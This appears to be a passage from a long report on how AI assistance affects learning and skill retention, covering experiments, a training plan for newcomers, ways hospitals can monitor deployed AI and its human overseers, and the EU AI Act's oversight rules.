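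When students asked for an answer, the plain chatbot got it right only about half the time. If students had absorbed its reasoning, its mistakes would have made them worse at the matching exam problems, but they did not. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. Unlike the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the experiment can't completely separate the effects of these two differences. A present-day chatbot would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students could still copy from it.

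In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues looked for a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Across three experiments with 1,222 people in total, some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more alone. Others worked alone throughout.

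| | Solved without help, after using AI | Solved without help, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Its gap of 6 percentage points is the fairer estimate for fractions. The difference it found in skipping could be due to chance.

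These adults had learned fractions years earlier and can't have forgotten them in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just warmed up on 11 problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so people who had just lost their assistant had little reason to try. The experiments are therefore better evidence about readiness and willingness than about lost knowledge. Willingness still matters for a newcomer, because someone who gives up sooner gets less practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes ordinary work seem slow.

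### How the learner uses the help

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who had not used the AI. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may already have been more likely to give up. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes this explanation less likely, but a pretest of three easy fractions can't measure motivation very well.

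Shen and Tamkin's main study found a similar pattern among 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the new library, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance.

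The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors, and the typical programmer with AI had run into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the library, so people who fixed them had to learn how it worked.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

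| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
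| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The best score comes from two people, too few to base a course on. The table is more useful as a warning about the third group, who were busy the whole time but were the slowest and learned the least. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

People may also use less help when it costs more. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. During a 20-minute middle phase, some could pay to see where one object belonged. The price was about 1.5 US cents for one group and 2.7 cents for another. People asked 6.7 times on average at the lower price and 3.3 times at the higher one, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

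After the help ended, all groups were equally accurate, but the group that had paid the lower price took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who never had AI. How often people had asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before they asked did. Each extra minute of thinking, out of the 20 available, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that trainers should focus less on how often newcomers ask for help and more on how long they think first.

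### Good work can hide poor understanding

A supervisor may not be able to tell from finished work who is learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly gave each student either a coding agent that edited their files or a chatbot that supplied at most a few lines of generic code. Students with the agent finished sooner and built games that worked better, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

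All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent started from better code but did not do much better, apparently because they understood it less. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but not with the agent. With the agent, weak and strong students' first submissions looked alike, which would make it hard for a supervisor to judge their skill from the code alone. Their answers to questions about the code still differed. Balepur and colleagues also found that students preferred the agent, even though they said they understood their code less with it.

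### Where AI has helped people learn

AI can also teach effectively. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 274 people studying algebra or statistics to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. People who received ChatGPT's hints learned more than those who received no help, and the two kinds of hint showed no clear difference in learning.

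*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether learners should work alone before getting AI help. 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text before taking a test without AI. Some had only the text, some also had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

Students who had the tutor throughout scored 8.6% higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 3.4% higher, a gain that could be chance. The researchers had expected the delay to help, but the students who waited scored lower than those who had the tutor throughout, though this difference is uncertain (p = 0.066). Students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others used it gradually as they read. The tutor helped most when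 students knew little at the start and were not inclined to procrastinate.

This result seems to contradict the mathematics experiment, but the tasks were different. A student practising equations can have the chatbot solve them. A student reading about economics has nothing to hand in, so the tutor mostly explains. The effect on learning probably depends on whether the AI does the step the learner is supposed to practise. Explaining a word early may help, even if giving the answer to an exercise early may not.

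### Trainee endoscopists

The most encouraging result from real work comes from bowel examinations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors at a Polish centre who had trained using AI that marks possible growths to three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised examinations. The comparison covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training.

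The doctors who had trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, a flatter kind of growth, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because of frequent alerts, including false ones. This is plausible because the software only marks a spot, and the trainee must still steer the camera, look and decide.

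But six doctors are too few to settle the question. The study included 6,000 patients, which makes the difference look precise, but the doctors may have differed in talent or in the quality of their teachers. Even if all three doctors who trained with AI had outperformed all three who did not, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The researchers also had no record of how well each doctor did during training.

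Randomised trials give stronger evidence, but about a different question. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes one in which AI raised trainees' adenoma detection by 13 percentage points, but this measured their performance while the AI was switched on. In the Norwegian trial from the previous section, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, inexperienced doctors also improved with AI but showed no clear lasting change after it was removed.

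### From one hour to years of training

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and tested people immediately. They can show that people learn less in that hour from one way of practising, but the loss might grow or disappear over a career. A newcomer who skips the basics may find every later skill harder to learn. But newcomers at work also find out what they don't know from colleagues, exams and embarrassing mistakes. They may also get better at using AI, and may use the time it saves to see more cases.

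Longer studies have not resolved this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no clear evidence that AI's effect depended on how long students used it, but even a long university course is short compared with medical training. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts of learners practised differently, but its tests could not establish that AI was the cause.

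Short experiments also don't show what happens when beginners' jobs disappear. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who had lost their skills, told Lenharo that AI will take over basic tasks people used to do early in their careers. A hospital that gives all its simple X-rays to an AI may have no easy cases left for trainees to learn on, however carefully it designs their tutor.

### A training plan

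The evidence supports some parts of a training plan better than others.

Learners should try a problem before they see a solution, as in the cognitive forcing designs described earlier. Fischer's result is a reason not to withhold the AI for a fixed time, so learners should be able to ask it what a term means or how something works whenever they like.

Giving newcomers hints before answers is a safer way to help them, though it isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. Students who used the guarded tutor avoided the harm caused by the plain chatbot, but their exam scores were no higher than those of students without AI.

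Trainers should withdraw help in stages, giving learners several hints at first, then fewer, then none, because the aim is for them to work unaided. None of these experiments tested this approach, so trainers should be ready to change the timing.

**Newcomers should be tested without AI, under supervision.** In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings. An unsupervised "no AI" exercise may therefore show little more than whether people followed the rule.

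Supervisors should ask newcomers to explain their reasons when the work is right as well as when it is wrong. The guarded tutor also asked for reasons when a student produced a correct answer without its guidance.

### A junior programmer's first year

Suppose a junior programmer joins the hospital team that maintains the sepsis alerts. The team's coding agent can already write most of the code. The junior must be able to read code, find faults and understand the system well enough to judge what the agent has written, but doesn't need to memorise syntax, which anyone can look up.

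In the second week, a ward reports that some alerts arrive twice. The junior spends 15 minutes looking for the cause and writes down a guess. The assistant then gives one hint at a time, with another attempt after each:

1. How does the program know that it has already sent an alert?
2. What would happen if the server restarted just after sending one?
3. These are the lines that send the alert and record it. Look at their order.
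4. The program records the alert only after sending it, so a restart in between makes it send the alert again. Here is a way to prevent that.

A few weeks later, the supervisor sets a similar fault in another part of the system, with only the first two hints available. Later faults come with no hints. Once the junior can find such faults alone, the agent may handle the routine ones.

| Months | What the junior does | What the assistant may do | Monthly test without AI |
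|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Writes small changes by hand | Explain anything, give hints, and show a solution after an attempt | Find faults in familiar code |
| 4 to 6 | Takes on larger changes | Write the kinds of code the junior has already mastered, and give fewer hints | Find faults in a colleague's code |
| 7 to 9 | Reviews the agent's work and explains it | Write most routine code | Find faults planted in the agent's code |
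| 10 to 12 | Works as the rest of the team does | Anything it does for the rest of the team | Diagnose a simulated breakdown |

Each test takes an hour and includes ten short faults. One bad result means little, because a junior who can find 70% of such faults will still find five or fewer in about 15% of tests. The supervisor should therefore look at three months of results together. If the junior's output keeps rising but the test scores stay flat, the agent is probably doing too much, and the junior should go back a stage. If the scores are high from the beginning, the junior can move on early.

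The supervisor also spends 15 minutes a week asking the junior about one recent change, such as why the program waits before resending an alert. Together with the tests, this takes about 25 hours a year. The junior will deliver less in the first few months than someone who lets the agent do everything. A manager who rewards juniors only for finished work will undermine the plan, because juniors can finish faster if they stop practising.

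### When the learner demands the answer

The junior will eventually ask the assistant for just the fix. Liu and colleagues compare assistants with human mentors, who sometimes withhold help because they care about what the learner will be able to do later, and they want developers to build AI that does the same. The case for this is stronger because learners are poor judges of what helps them. The Turkish students did not notice that the plain chatbot had harmed their learning, and Balepur's students preferred the tool that left them understanding less.

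But the assistant usually doesn't know what the person wants to learn. Someone who asks for a formula may be a student avoiding homework or a nurse who needs a spreadsheet to work by noon. Adults are entitled to decide that a skill isn't worth their time, and an assistant that lectured them about effort would be very irritating. Refusing to give the answer may also achieve nothing, because the person can ask another chatbot. The guarded tutor worked in classrooms where a teacher and another member of staff kept students from opening other websites.

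A general assistant should therefore give the answer when someone asks for it. If the person seems to be learning, it can first offer a choice, such as "Would you like a hint or the whole solution?", and then give whichever the person picks. It can also offer a similar problem afterwards.

An assistant in a training programme can be stricter, because the learner has agreed to a goal and knows the rules. It could ask for one more attempt before showing the solution, and explain why. People studying alone can agree to similar rules by turning on a learning mode, which several chatbots now have, when they start work. Following that choice respects them more than having the assistant guess what they would want, because they made it before they were tired and stuck.

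Even a strict assistant needs an exception for emergencies. If the sepsis alerts stop working at two in the morning and the junior is on call, the assistant should help fix them as quickly as possible. The junior can work out what went wrong the next day, using a copy of the system with the fault put back in.

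## Checking the system after it is in use

Somebody will notice within hours if a ward's sepsis alerts stop arriving, but it can take years to notice that most alerts are wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning built into their electronic patient records, before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez describes the first such test, from 2021, which covered 38,455 hospital stays.

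The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of other patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right. These rates imply about 66 sepsis cases in every 1,000 stays, with 22 flagged, 44 missed and about 159 false alerts.

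Doctors could not see this from the bedside because they received alerts one patient at a time. They could tell that many alerts were false, but the model produced no alert for a patient it missed, so nothing prompted doctors to connect that patient with the model.

A fault can also go unnoticed because it affects only some patients. Sánchez describes a commercial program that selected people for extra care by using past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. When a simulation used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital should therefore calculate its results separately for each large group of patients.

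### What to record

For each case, the system should record:

- the person's first judgement, if they made one before seeing the AI's answer
- the AI's answer, its confidence and its version number
- the final decision, with a reason if it differs from the AI's answer
- the time between opening the case and deciding
- what later turned out to be true

An organisation that records each person's judgement before and after seeing the AI's answer, along with that answer and the outcome, can sort cases into the eight reliance patterns that Campagner and colleagues use. It can then check whether the person and the AI together still do better than either alone. Staff who normally see the AI's answer immediately can give their own judgement first in a random tenth of cases.

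The outcome is the hardest item to get. A hospital usually investigates the patients its AI flags, so it learns about false alerts but not about misses. To find misses, it has to review some patients who had no alert. This review can be quick when a model is as poor as Epic's sepsis model was. About 819 of every 1,000 hospital stays had no alert, and 44 of those involved sepsis, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about five missed cases.

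Many hospitals do not yet monitor their AI. Ten participants in the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not doing so, mostly because their AI was still in early trials. A fairly common way to evaluate AI was to compare its past results with radiologists' reports. This is simple, but if the radiologists had seen the AI's answer before writing their reports, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer was right.

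### Monthly rates and warning signs

Suppose the hospital knows the outcome of 1,000 cases from one month. The AI was wrong in 50, and staff overruled it in 20 of these. They also overruled it in 19 of the 950 cases it got right.

- share of the AI's errors caught: 20 / 50 = 40%
- share of its right answers spoiled: 19 / 950 = 2%
- override rate: 39 / 1,000 = 3.9%

The first two rates matter most, but the hospital may have to wait months for the outcomes. The override rate is available immediately, and it sets a limit on how many errors staff can be catching:

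share of errors caught ≤ override rate / AI's error rate

If overrides fall to 5 in 1,000 while the AI is still wrong in 50, staff are catching at most 10% of its errors.

Sánchez warns against using the override rate alone to judge staff. A rate near zero may mean that staff have stopped thinking, but it may also mean that the AI is accurate, the cases are easy or the software makes it hard to disagree. A high rate may reflect irritation with false alerts rather than careful checking. Small changes can also be due to chance. If staff usually overrule the AI 39 times a month, chance alone could easily produce a monthly count anywhere from about 27 to 51.

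| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall towards zero | A new version makes fewer errors | Review a sample of accepted answers without showing the reviewer the AI's |
| Decisions get faster on hard cases | Staff have learned the software | See whether they still open the evidence, and whether easy cases sped up too |
| Unaided scores drop | The test cases were harder | Repeat the test with cases of known difficulty |
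| The AI flags more or fewer patients than usual | The patients have changed | Compare recent patients with earlier ones, and look for a software update or a broken data feed |

"Hard cases" needs a fixed definition, such as cases where the AI's confidence is below 70%. If the typical time staff spend on hard cases falls from 90 seconds to 35 while easy cases still take 30, they have probably started treating the two alike.

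For the last row, *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, a study of AI in breast screening, recommends tracking the spread of the AI's scores for all examinations, and separately for those a radiologist flagged, those that led to a recall and those followed by a cancer diagnosis. A shift in the overall spread can reveal a problem before any outcomes are known.

### Planted test cases

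When real errors are rare, a hospital may wait a long time to learn whether staff would catch one. Airports have the same problem with bombs, so many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item had been added. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. European rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the added items.

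Planting targets is meant to measure screeners' performance and make them better at finding real threats. The reason to expect improvement is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

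In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no clear rise in false alarms. But when students had to look for two letters, planting extra displays of one letter mostly helped them find that letter. A hospital should therefore plant the kinds of error its AI makes, which it can take from its own log.

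Chen and Howe found less benefit in a simulation of breast screening. They compared having two people check every image with having one person check each image among many planted targets, which kept the workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, people looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. With planted targets, they found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. The planted targets had mainly made them more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

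Telling people the result of every ordinary case is not clearly a good substitute. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and that this effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Perhaps constant feedback teaches people how rare the targets are.

Planted images measure screeners' skill reasonably well if there are enough of them. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million from four years at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. However, planted items were easier to find on average, so a screener who finds 90% of them will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

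It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was luck. Scores with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images per half-year. The standard formula for a test that is k times as long is:

new reliability = k × old / [1 + (k − 1) × old]

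If a hospital's cases behaved like the airport's, a nurse's score from 20 planted cases instead of 100 would have a reliability of only 0.32. The hospital could use such scores to judge the whole ward, but not to decide which nurse needs retraining.

Planted images can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems modest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimate that without badly aligned items, screeners at one airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

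Tests also become too easy as people improve or start to recognise the images. At the airport Buser studied, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, because most screeners were scoring near the maximum. Screeners may also relax and wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that a suspicious item in it was not a planted one.

An airport can remove an imaginary gun from the screen at once, but made-up advice about a current patient could affect that patient's treatment. A hospital should therefore plant only old cases with known outcomes, in work such as reading scans, and reveal each one as soon as the clinician has answered. It should tell staff that it plants cases, but not which ones. Some should contain correct advice, because otherwise staff would do best by overruling the AI whenever a case looked like a test.

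### Auditing skills without the AI

Planted cases show whether people catch the AI's errors. The hospital has to compare people's unaided results with results from before it introduced the AI to find out whether they can still do the work alone. Sánchez proposes regular audits of this kind but notes that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a change they can detect.

The second question has a partial answer in arithmetic. Suppose that a hospital wants to detect a fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rate from 28% to 22%, about the size of the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. The number of examinations it needs in each period is:

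n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall:

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 813

With only 200 examinations in each period, the hospital would detect a fall of this size about 28% of the time, so finding no fall would be very little evidence that none had occurred.

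The formula assumes that every examination is independent, but examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. To allow for this, the hospital multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how alike they are. If each doctor does 40 and ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.78, and the hospital needs about 1,450 examinations in each period from about 36 doctors. Adding doctors helps more than adding examinations by the same few. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results reduces the number needed, because it removes the stable differences between them.

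Few hospitals have that many endoscopists, so several hospitals could pool their results. They could also use recorded videos that all contain a growth, so that every viewing tests whether the doctor finds one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of growths found takes about 290 viewings in each period, or roughly 20 videos for each of 15 doctors, before allowing for clustering. But videos test ability, so each hospital still needs results from ordinary work without AI to detect reduced effort.

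### Outage drills

Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, has noticed that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable. A drill without the AI lets staff list the problems behind that discomfort so that they can be fixed.

The hospital could hide the AI's alerts from ward staff for two hours while a supervisor in another room still sees them and steps in if a patient is at risk. It would record how long staff take to notice the missing alerts, whether they know who is now responsible for watching each patient, and how long a patient with suspected sepsis waits for a doctor. It should also time the recovery, when staff have to enter everything they wrote on paper and the AI may raise dozens of old alerts at once.

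A more difficult drill, best done in simulation, leaves the alerts on but supplies the AI with blood pressure readings from six hours earlier. Nothing on the screen looks broken, so staff have to notice that the AI's answers no longer fit the patients.

Some drills can eventually stop. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner also quotes, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. A hospital should drop a drill only when it has similar evidence that the backup skill is no longer needed.

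### Retesting after an update

An update can make an AI more accurate overall and still cause new problems. Suppose the old version got 50 of 1,000 local test cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, but the old version got 25 of those 40 right. Staff who have learned where the old version tends to fail will not expect these new errors. The hospital should run both versions on the same cases, read the 25 new errors and tell staff what those errors have in common.

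The hospital should also check that the alert threshold still corresponds to the same level of risk. If an update raises every risk score slightly, the ward may get twice as many alerts from the same patients. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions* mentions a Swedish platform, VAI-B, where hospitals can upload their own images and test several commercial AI systems on them. A hospital without such a service can keep a few hundred past cases for testing and run the new version alongside the old one for some weeks without showing its output to staff. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance and to restore the previous version on request.

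### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness helps only partly.

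Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the systems perform, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for some purposes, since a cancer that screening missed may take longer to appear.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing whether a person is likely to repay a loan. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Sánchez notes that these products include most medical devices with AI.

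Some other laws already apply. Since January 2025, health insurers in California have had to leave any decision that care is medically unnecessary to a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as fully automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a signature alone may not be enough.

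### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes although the machines had left them with confusing information and little time.

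Rules that require a human overseer can make this worse. Sánchez points out that a hospital can satisfy a demand for a "human in the loop" by having somebody countersign recommendations without examining them. The signature does not protect the patient, but it does identify a person who can be sued. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

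The reply is that removing the overseer would not make anyone else more responsible, and that some overseers could have prevented the harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and could have braked. US investigators blamed this inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and found no basis for charging the company. Elish's criticism fits how blame was assigned, but the case shows that Uber relied on a human check without making sure it worked, not that the check was pointless.

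Whether a check can work depends on whether the overseer has enough time, information, authority and skill, and an organisation can test for each.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long a proper check takes and compare it with the time available per case |
| Information | Give the overseer wrong answers from the log and see whether the screen contains what they need to detect them |
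| Authority | Count how often managers reverse or question an override, and how many steps it takes to make one |
| Skill | Use the unaided audit |

A hospital reviewer who gets 160 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, even a skilled and conscientious reviewer must sign at least 80 without one. The hospital can hire another reviewer or send only the 80 riskiest cases for review. If it does neither, it should record the decisions that weren't properly checked as automated and accept responsibility for them itself.
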